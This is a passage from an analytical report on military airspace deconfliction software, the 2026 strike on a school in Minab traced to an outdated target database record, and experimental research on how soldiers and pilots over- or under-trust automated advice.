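Speed can therefore make clearance safer, as well as letting a unit fire sooner. The Army claims, in Ballew's article for DVIDS, the US military's media service, that its Realtime Airspace Management Suite cut deconfliction from over 45 minutes to under 5. In 45 minutes a helicopter at 120 knots could fly about 167 kilometres, so a position that staff noted at the start would be useless by the end. Even five minutes leaves 25 kilometres of uncertainty, as the example above shows, unless the positions keep updating. The suite is meant to run its calculations on live data.

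Ballew doesn't define the task that took 45 minutes or give the number of trials. The Washington Times reported 20 minutes for the older process, which included checking troops on the ground and the weapon's readiness as well as the airspace, so a longer list of checks apparently took less than half the time. The Army may have measured a harder case in July, with more headquarters or aircraft involved.

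The Army is also reporting on its own system, and the two officials Ballew quotes work for the aviation directorate that helped develop it. The article cites no independent test and gives no rate of missed conflicts or false alarms. A fair test would also measure the older method's errors on the same traffic, since the tired people using it surely made mistakes too.

DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) is the closest source to an outside view. Its reporter spent four days at the same exercise and spoke to dozens of soldiers. Soldiers found the real-time location tracking useful, but said that equipment lost its connection fairly often, some applications didn't show all the data they needed, and hardware overheated. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. These complaints are about the Army's new command network as a whole, but the airspace suite works within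 that network. A lost connection is dangerous if the screen keeps showing a helicopter's last position as though it were current.

In December 2025 the Artillery Execution Suite could not compute some of the missions that the 4th Infantry Division wanted to fire, The Washington Times reported. The detailed weather data that cannons need still came from a system more than 15 years old, which was difficult to connect securely to the new network. Wind and air density change a shell's arc, so outdated weather data could make the airspace display show the shell's path in the wrong place. Users can see when the program fails to produce an answer, but they may get no sign that an answer is based on old data.

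At the November 2025 press call, Joe Welch said the new airspace tools were not yet connected to the artillery program but would need to be. By July 2026, the staff could see flight corridors and artillery fire on a single screen. That should remove the mismatches between AFATDS and TAIS, but, as with Maven, staff no longer have a second system to compare with the first. To find a corridor entered in the wrong place, they would have to ask the aircrew or compare the entry with the original order.

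### Drones that nobody can see on the display

The airspace picture is weakest for small drones. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, certain small drones that don't interfere with other flights are exempt from the airspace control order, so staff may have neither a track nor a reservation for them. Many small drones also don't report their position to the airspace staff, and the operator may be the only person who knows where one is. Staff can't use the distance formula without a last known position. According to Ballew, drones are planned for the airspace suite but not yet included.

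A February 2026 DVIDS article describes units having to separate thousands of small drones from helicopters in a large war, too many for individual calls to be practical. It reports that the Army's September 2025 handbook on the subject favours procedural control because communications often fail in contested areas. Under this method, units give the drones an altitude band or a restricted zone and keep other aircraft out of it.

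An Army aviation task force in Europe turned this into a three-colour scheme. On green, when no helicopter flights are planned, small drones may fly up to 500 feet. On amber, they keep to the sides of planned helicopter corridors. Red grounds all small drones, and the task force reserves it for emergencies and sudden changes of mission. The colours suit the drone operators, who are often former infantry soldiers with no pilot training. The task force intended to test the plan in an exercise in April 2026, so the article has no results from that test.

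A colour signal still has to reach every drone operator. If a red signal takes three minutes to reach the last operator, who then needs another minute to land the drone, a helicopter at 120 knots will fly about 15 kilometres in those four minutes. A slow approval causes the same problem when staff clear a shot. Before sending a helicopter through on short notice, staff would need to confirm that the drone units had received the signal and acted on it.

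Shells endanger small drones mainly near the battery and near the target. On the shallow arc described earlier, over flat ground, a shell climbs past 500 feet within about 400 metres of the gun and stays above that height until it nears the target. A commander might reasonably accept the loss of a drone that is circling there to observe the strike. An unreported drone matters much more when staff move a helicopter down into the drones' height band to avoid a shell, because a collision could kill the helicopter's crew.

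These agreements don't bind an enemy. In a request to industry reported by DefenseScoop, the Army asked for airspace management that can cope with large numbers of friendly, neutral and enemy users as well as electronic warfare. Enemy and neutral operators will not have seen the airspace control order, and staff can't ask an enemy drone team where its drone is. To track those aircraft, staff depend on radar and other sensors, which may miss small, low-flying ones, so an area that looks empty on the display may still contain aircraft.

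## How is a target checked, and what happens when the record is out of date?

Several groups of people usually check a target before American forces strike it, but most of them start from the same database entry. If that entry is wrong, they may all approve the target. This appears to have happened in February 2026, when American missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, that US records still listed as a naval facility.

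Unlike the helicopter in the valley, a building does not move, so staff can prepare a strike on it years ahead and may then leave its record unchecked during that time.

### From a database entry to an approved strike

A planned American target usually begins as a record in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the US military's main store of information on foreign forces and installations. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for the database. A combatant command uses it to build a target list for its campaign.

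The record describes the invented two-storey building from earlier as a militia headquarters. In target vetting, analysts check that description against new images and review any disagreement about what the building is. In target validation, staff ask whether an attack on a militia headquarters would be lawful and useful. They also check whether the building is on the no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools. Then they estimate how many civilians the chosen weapon might harm, and may pick a smaller weapon or a different hour. Finally, a commander approves or rejects the strike.

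Vetting is the only one of these steps that directly tests what the building is. If the building is now a clinic but is still recorded as a militia headquarters, it will pass validation, because a headquarters is a lawful target. It also won't be on the no-strike list. Suppose 15 people live in houses close enough to be in danger, and 60 patients and workers are in the clinic. The estimate will include the 15 neighbours but not the 60 people inside, because targeting staff think everyone in the building belongs to the militia.

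US joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, sets the rules for checking targets. The document isn't public, but Bloomberg reporters reviewed it for *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, June 2026). Under the doctrine, commanders and planners must distinguish military objectives from civilian ones, and commanders are responsible for the decision to strike. However, target vetting is an "optional process" that the joint force commander may start once the target list exists.

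A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a new campaign. The law of armed conflict obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so a commander who skips vetting must meet that duty some other way.

A review by civilian-harm specialists is not mandatory either, although it had become routine in recent years, according to a second Bloomberg investigation, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026, printed in the Los Angeles Times in September). These specialists map a target's civilian surroundings and propose less dangerous ways to strike it. American staffs treat the no-strike comparison and the estimate of civilian harm as standard for a planned strike, but public accounts of the April revision don't explain how much a commander may shorten them.

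The doctrine also makes MIDB the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. Comparing the lists can reveal a contradiction, such as a building that one analyst entered as a headquarters and another entered as a clinic, but not a change that nobody entered.

### Targets that staff find during the fighting

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes how US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, normally handles targets it selects in advance. Each target goes on a list that the US has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Human reviewers review the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally request a computer-vision check for changes in satellite images of the site.

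Staff can't do all of this for a target they discover during the fighting. If a drone crew sees a missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes, someone has to identify it, look for civilians nearby, check the rules of engagement and get approval before then. A new satellite image or a review by a second team of analysts would probably come too late.

The crew can see the launcher now, while the record of a planned target may be years old. But people can misread a live picture too. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification, according to the Los Angeles Times.

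When a target is planned in advance, staff can use the time before the operation to check whether an old record is still accurate. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* quotes Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, who told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as acting under attack with no time to plan. The Minab school was on a list of planned targets, so it should have had a fuller review than a target chosen under attack.

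### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and grounds of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, while the school was in session.

Counts of the dead differ. In June, the Los Angeles Times reported nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children; in September, it reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a WBOI radio interview, cites Drop Site News for at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students were killed, according to Ali and Stewart's Reuters report, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (2026). Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for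 at least 168 dead. The Iranian Red Crescent counted 175, but Reuters had not independently confirmed that figure when it published the investigation that The Business Standard ran as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

The school building was once part of the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up to separate the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. Bloomberg's analysis found that the separating walls and entrances seemed complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

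The school also had a website and was active on social media. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. Reporters found most of this evidence within three weeks of the strike.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, ordered an investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to conduct it. The general submitted the results in April, but the Pentagon does not seem to have released them, despite demands from Congress. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to delay publication until after the elections at the earliest.

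Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom took part in the investigation. They may have reasons to stress one failure over another, and outsiders cannot compare their accounts with the full findings. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relays another Bloomberg report.

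### The analyst's note and the old database

In 2019 an intelligence analyst studying possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site. The analyst recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, and nobody told commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times. Over the following years, people reviewed the same building several more times, but none of them updated the database.

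It isn't publicly known why those reviews changed nothing, but the age of the images is one clue. According to the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery nobody had updated for seven years. That imagery would date from about 2019, after the playground and painted walls had appeared, yet NDTV reports that it didn't show the school. The dates may be approximate, or the image may have been too coarse to show what the building had become. Or reviewers may have seen the changes and failed to recognise a school, in which case a newer image might not have helped.

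MIDB dates from the 1980s, and people often enter changes to it by hand. Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then director of the DIA, told FedTech (2019) that the agency's large data sets "don't talk to one another". In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs.

The DIA has been developing a replacement for MIDB, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work. In October 2024 officials expected MARS to be fully operational about a year late (Defense One, *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late*, 2024). By June 2026 both systems were in use, but the full move to MARS was years behind schedule and authoritative target data still came from MIDB.

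MARS might make it easier to enter a change, but someone would still have to connect it to the tools analysts use to record what they see. At least two systems for remarks on imagery have historically had no link to the authoritative target database, people familiar with them told Bloomberg. An analyst can therefore notice and record that a base has become a school without affecting the target list.

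Keeping the records current also takes a lot of work. In the mid-2010s some American target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. A similar effort for several thousand targets in North Korea began in 2017, and updating the critical ones took more than a year. At a rate of 5,000 records a year, updating 1,000 would take about ten weeks. For the opening strikes on Iran, staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express.

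The DIA has to choose which records to refresh first. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been among its top priorities because the agency concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. When the White House made Iran's navy a priority, staff would have needed to re-check the navy records before relying on them.

### Why more reviewers may not find the error

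Suppose 1 percent of the buildings on a target list change from military to civilian use each year. After five years without updates, about 49 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong. The true rate may be much lower or higher, but even slow change can produce dozens of errors on a long list.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, finding 40 and missing 10. But if 30 of the 50 errors come from a database that the reviewer also relies on and can't check against another source, the reviewer can catch only the other 20. At the same rate, they find 16 and miss 4, so 34 wrong targets remain.

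Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps:

| Number of reviews | Wrong targets left if each reviewer can catch any error | Wrong targets left if 30 errors come from the shared database |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 34 |
| 2 | 2 | 30.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 30.2 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 30.0 |

The figures are averages. If there are *e* errors, *s* of them come from the shared source, and each of *n* reviewers catches a fraction *c* of the others, then *s* + (*e* − *s*)(1 − *c*)*ⁿ* errors remain. Extra reviews reduce only the second term. A reviewer who catches half of all errors but uses a separate source would cut the 34 errors left after the first review to 17.

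Repeated approval also makes staff too confident. A commander who believes the five reviews were independent would put the chance that an approved target is wrong at about 1 in 60,000, assuming the reviewers rejected no good targets. The real chance in this example is about 1 in 33, but the commander can't tell that from the five signatures.

This resembles what officials described at Minab. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. A lawyer who accepts that a school is a naval facility can do the legal work properly and still approve the attack.

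In this case, a reviewer could have found independent evidence by comparing a current satellite image with an old one, or by searching for the location on public maps and websites. Staff could also have asked an ally, although an ally may hold a copy of the same mistaken record. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post, in a report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that nobody discussed this target with Israel's military beforehand.

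Centcom's civilian-harm team had ten people before the Pentagon cut it to one. If a search of public sources took ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about 17 hours each for ten people.

### What Maven did

The wrong record entered the Maven Smart System, targeting software that combines more than 150 data inputs, along with the records of other possible targets. The school site became one of the targets recommended for the first day, people involved in the investigation told Bloomberg. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to assess how proposed targets fitted an operation's objectives. Much of that work now took several minutes.

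The Los Angeles Times reports that some people at Centcom expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target, though officials did not know why those people had expected this. Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence against its software. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often develop their own understanding of what such software does.

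This misunderstanding is dangerous because it can make both sides less careful. If analysts think the software has checked the record, they may spend their time on the weapon and the timing. The company may reasonably think the analysts checked the record before entering it.

CNN's sources describe a different failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their claim that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". Both accounts could be true. The alerts may have shown only the age of the information, while staff expected the software to find contradictions in its content. If so, staff chose not to recheck the information despite an alert, which would be hard to call blind trust in a machine.

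It would help to know how many targets carried the same alert. If nearly every record on the list was old, a warning on each one would not have told staff which to examine first, and under time pressure they might have treated the warnings as routine. But the warnings would still have been correct, and having so many old records would be a reason to narrow the list or delay the strikes.

Reports differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is a smaller part of the system. According to Military Times, Claude semi-autonomously ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account traces the mistaken entry for the school to Claude.

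### Was the record or the speed at fault?

Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Analysts failed to recognise the changes in the satellite images, and either missed the public information about the school or left it out of the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the existing human-led system. A closer look at the imagery, or an internet search, might have prevented the strike.

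Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. The record was wrong years before the war, and the reviews that followed the analyst's note failed to correct it, even though they were apparently not part of a rush to start a war. This is strong evidence that the error did not begin with Maven, and that extra time alone might not have fixed it.

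Bloomberg's account focuses more on how staff worked in the last days before the strike. Officials close to the investigation described a compressed schedule, too much reliance on AI, and a decision to leave civilian-harm specialists out of the planning. None of those specialists reviewed the site. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it.

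These accounts are compatible, since one mainly concerns how the error began and the other why nobody caught it. An old database error causes harm only when someone uses it to plan an attack, and the last reviewers were supposed to find such errors. Officers are expected to update old DIA data with data or images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Centcom reviewed targets before the operation, but that it was uncertain whether anyone had started the optional formal vetting described in doctrine. It is therefore still hard to tell whether that vetting failed or never took place. Bloomberg's sources also couldn't tell whether a civilian-harm review would have flagged a problem.

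Whether more automation would have caught the change depends on what that automation does. Software that reads "naval facility" in MIDB and ranks naval facilities will recommend the school, while software that compares satellite images might detect a new wall and a playground. But under the practice Albergotti describes, reviewers requested that comparison after noticing an anomaly themselves, so it could not help if nobody noticed one.

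Automated image checks also make mistakes. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence, according to Military Times. Its developers had trained it on the wrong data. A program with that record would be a poor basis for approving targets. However, a program that isn't accurate enough to approve targets could still help choose which records people should examine, if it caught enough real errors without flagging almost everything.

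Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the original Project Maven, has made points that support both accounts. He said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. But he also warned of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review".

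### Belgrade, 1999

An earlier American strike shows that human reviewers can miss an error in a target record even when no modern AI is involved. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had relied on old maps and poor methods, and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times.

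George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin". The case closely resembles Minab, but the errors differed. In Belgrade the CIA attached the wrong identity to a building, while at Minab the identity had once been correct. Looking up when someone last confirmed the record would have been a good first check at Minab. It might not have caught the Belgrade error, because someone could have recently confirmed the record using the same maps.

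The Belgrade case also weakens the argument that speed and AI were necessary causes of the Minab strike, though they may still have contributed. If software lets the same number of people process many more targets, old errors have more chances to lead to a strike, and each person has less time to find them.

### Changes since the strike

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff use more public information, and Centcom has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the new functions told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies.

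That suggests the checks are useful, but there is no public figure for how many errors they miss or how many correct records they flag. The Pentagon could measure this by planting known errors among old records and counting how many the software and the analysts find. The test would need to include sites that changed use without obvious building work, since a new playground at a school is easier to spot than a change of tenants in an office.

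Maven still can't correct MIDB by itself. Keeping a person involved makes sense because a mistaken automatic correction could remove a hospital from the no-strike list. But someone then has to act on each flag. If an analyst removes a school from one target list and nobody corrects the authoritative record in MIDB, the next staff to use it will start with the same error.

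## Do people trust automated advice too much or too little?

People do both. In laboratory flight tasks, people with an automated monitor missed problems that it failed to report, even though their instruments showed the problems. In recent experiments with soldiers and officer cadets, people who received automated advice about a target often ignored it, or trusted it less than they would have trusted a human analyst's. Both findings can be right because the experiments tested different mistakes under different conditions.

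### Missing what the software missed

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help.

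The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students who relied on it often missed problems it failed to report (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations when they were wrong (errors of commission). In both situations, they responded correctly far less often than students who had only the instruments, even though both groups could read the same gauges.

To test whether the students were simply careless, a related research report, *Automation*, compared performance on the same events with and without an aid. It found that the omission errors came from having the aid, not from a general tendency towards complacency.

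People can make an error of commission without deciding to trust the machine. Suppose the software labels a clinic a headquarters, and the file contains a recent photograph of ambulances there. One officer never opens the photograph, another opens it and decides that the militia must be using ambulances, and a third looks at it without taking in what it shows. All three approve the strike, and their log entries look the same.

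The aid also did some good. *Automation* found that it modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails. If it raises the detection rate by *g* when it works and lowers it by *l* when it fails, it helps on average only if

share of events on which the aid fails < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose an automated aid raises people's accuracy by 2 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 40 when it fails. The aid helps overall only if it fails on fewer than about 1 event in 21. Researchers have to make an aid fail fairly often to have errors to count, so an aid that makes people worse in the laboratory could still help them in service. But this calculation treats all events as equally important, and one missed helicopter may outweigh many small gains.

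Mosier, Skitka and Heers found similar errors among professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays, so the errors are not limited to novices such as students. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers only discovered this pattern afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots tend to feel responsible.

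Pilots were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. This is a reason to be cautious about interviews in which officers describe how they check software, since an officer may sincerely remember looking at a recent image that the file never contained.

In a 2004 conference paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, the engineer Mary Cummings applied this research to work such as air traffic control and military command. She argued that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. She therefore advised against high levels of automation where conditions change quickly, because no aid could be perfectly reliable there. Her examples came largely from aviation, and there was still little evidence about how soldiers would treat advice on targets.

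### How experience with AI affects reliance

In the largest experiment set in national security, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. *International Studies Quarterly* published their paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in 2024.

Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had first practised on five pictures and learned how many they got right. After each of ten test pictures, most participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct, and described the adviser as either having "extensive testing and training" or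 still being in training.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. The advice often matched the answer they had already given, so they weren't necessarily resisting it in the other 77 percent. They switched most often when the advice came from a well-trained human analyst. But when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an algorithm than for a person.

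Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with moderate experience of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. They measured experience with a score from 0 to 1 that combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. Their model predicted that people with the lowest score would switch 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate score and 16 percent for those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

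The evidence for the rise among beginners is stronger than the evidence for the fall among experts. The model's coefficients imply that the 16 percent applies to a score of 1, but nobody in the survey scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the same equation gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no experience. The survey also included very few experts, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants fully answered both quiz questions about AI.

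Skill at the task mattered too. People who got none of the practice pictures right switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right. This is sensible, since someone who can't tell the aircraft apart is unlikely to do worse by taking the advice.

The switching rate alone can't show whether people trusted the advice too much, because a switch may correct a mistake or cause one. The advice was correct only about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers, so someone who could see the aircraft clearly would have done best to ignore it. Participants didn't know the advice was this unreliable, and the researchers had told many of them that the adviser was well tested.

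One part of the survey does measure judgement. Among people who did badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at the switches that either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Only about half of these switches were corrections for those with the least AI experience, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. Experience may therefore help people tell good advice from bad, but this is a correlation, and people with more AI experience may differ in other ways.

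### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, which were used to measure automation bias, participants could check the answer by comparing the picture with a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The intervals don't overlap, but the cadets made only 20 such errors in total.

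Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in training, while the description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. The cadets used the description as someone with calibrated trust would, although the well-tested adviser in this experiment was no more likely to be right.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, which at West Point includes teaching about AI, explains the difference, but they say they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it three years later, by which time many people had started using AI chatbots. The cadets may also have tried harder, since they received a little course credit and could expect to use such systems in their careers. Experience with AI did not predict errors in a model that also included whether the respondent was a cadet,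 so knowledge of AI may not be what protected the cadets.

The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent. For the public, the figures were 45.1 and 9.0 percent. These results make it look as if cadets rejected good advice about eleven times as often as they accepted bad advice.

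But the cadets' percentages are shares of 516 rounds, which is roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent). The 516 rounds therefore seem to include some in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, received correct advice and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves rather than because they distrusted the AI. The 44 percent shouldn't be read as the share of good advice that cadets distrusted.

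### What Australian cadets saw for themselves

Another experiment tested advice that appears on top of the evidence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed short films to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. When a stranger came into view, the trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed this only after a positive identification of hostile intent.

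The stranger carried a weapon in some films and a phone or camera in others. Some films had no labels, while others had labels like those that image-recognition software puts around objects. The researchers made some labels correct and others wrong.

Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. Their accuracy depended heavily on what the stranger was holding. In one set of films, the researchers' estimates imply that about 93 percent of decisions were correct when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent when it was a camera, assuming the model is an ordinary logistic regression, as its format suggests. Correct labels could therefore have prevented many errors, but the trainees seem to have made little use of them.

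The researchers had warned trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, so it doesn't show that labels have no influence.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica of a targeting system

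The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an automated system. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

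The researchers report "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in the study's abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). They also report that explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of these effects, so it is hard to say how many decisions the aversion would change. Shereshevsky describes the research as a single study with clear limitations.

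The result still matters because legal scholars and ethicists often assume that officers will approve whatever a targeting system proposes. Shereshevsky points out that much of this writing leaves out research on algorithm aversion in high-risk decisions. His experiment gives reason to doubt that soldiers automatically defer to a machine, at least when they consider one strike at a time and can see the harm it may cause.

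However, a gap between two approval rates doesn't show which rate was right. Participants may have been too suspicious of the system or too trusting of the human officers. If a strike would have been a mistake, participants who rejected it because a machine proposed it still made the better decision. To tell aversion from reasonable caution, researchers would need to know how accurate each source was and which strikes participants should have approved.

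### Why the results can all be true

The flight experiments and the targeting experiments mostly tested different errors. The students in the flight simulator missed problems when the computer didn't flag them. The West Point experiment could not detect such errors of omission, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The Israeli participants were also shown a proposed strike, so their answers don't show whether they would have noticed something the system left out.

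Trust also depends on how much people can see for themselves. The Australian trainees could look at the stranger's hands. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the harder pictures raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. An analyst who reads "headquarters, high confidence" can't see inside the building and may have little evidence to check the software's answer against.

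Visibility and time both changed in the harder pictures, so that survey can't show how much time pressure contributed by itself. The military experiments haven't settled this either. A tired operator with ten seconds to clear a shot might accept an answer from the software that they would question if they had ten minutes.

Training probably explains some, but not all, of the difference between the students and the cadets. The professional pilots had far more training than the students and still made errors with automation. Training in one kind of check may also do little to improve another. For example, a cadet who has learned to distrust a chatbot's answers won't necessarily notice that a corridor is missing from a display.

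Participants in an experiment also don't face the consequences of their choices. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Participants in such a survey can easily give the answer that seems most responsible, which is probably to hesitate when a machine proposes a strike that could kill many civilians. In a real headquarters, refusal may mean that friendly troops stay under fire or that a commander asks why the target list is so short. But the prospect of real deaths might also make an officer more careful than any survey could, so it isn't clear whether the experiments overstate or understate officers' caution.

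The finding about collateral damage is also worrying, because soldiers may not question an estimate of civilian harm that is wrongly low if it is high estimates that make them suspicious. In the invented case of the clinic, the estimate leaves out the patients and workers inside, so the officer sees a fairly low number and has less reason to hesitate. An old record can therefore cause a mistake and also prevent the high estimate that would have made someone question it.

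Finally, the military experiments were too short for participants to get used to a system that was nearly always right. The Australian trainees watched 12 films, and the cadets identified 10 aircraft after practising. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a system makes one mistake per 200 recommendations on average, there is about a 61 percent chance that an officer's first 100 will all be correct. By then the officer may have stopped checking carefully, and may approve the first mistake without finding out about it.

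The same officer can trust automated advice too much and too little on the same shift. For example, an officer might quickly approve 80 routine targets and then reject several sound recommendations because the estimated civilian harm is high. The officer's average level of trust could look about right, even though they checked the routine targets too lightly and judged the others too harshly.

### Agreeing more often and judging better

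An explanation can make people less averse to a system without making them any better at spotting its mistakes. In an invented example, officers review 100 of a system's recommendations, 90 of them right and 10 wrong, first without explanations and then with explanations.

| | Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without explanations | 60 | 2 |
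| With explanations | 81 | 7 |

With explanations, aversion has clearly fallen, because officers reject only 9 good recommendations instead of 30. But they also accept 7 wrong ones instead of 2. Their acceptance rate has risen from 67 to 90 percent for right recommendations and from 20 to 70 percent for wrong ones. The gap between the two rates has shrunk from 47 percentage points to 20, which means the officers have become worse at telling when the system is wrong.

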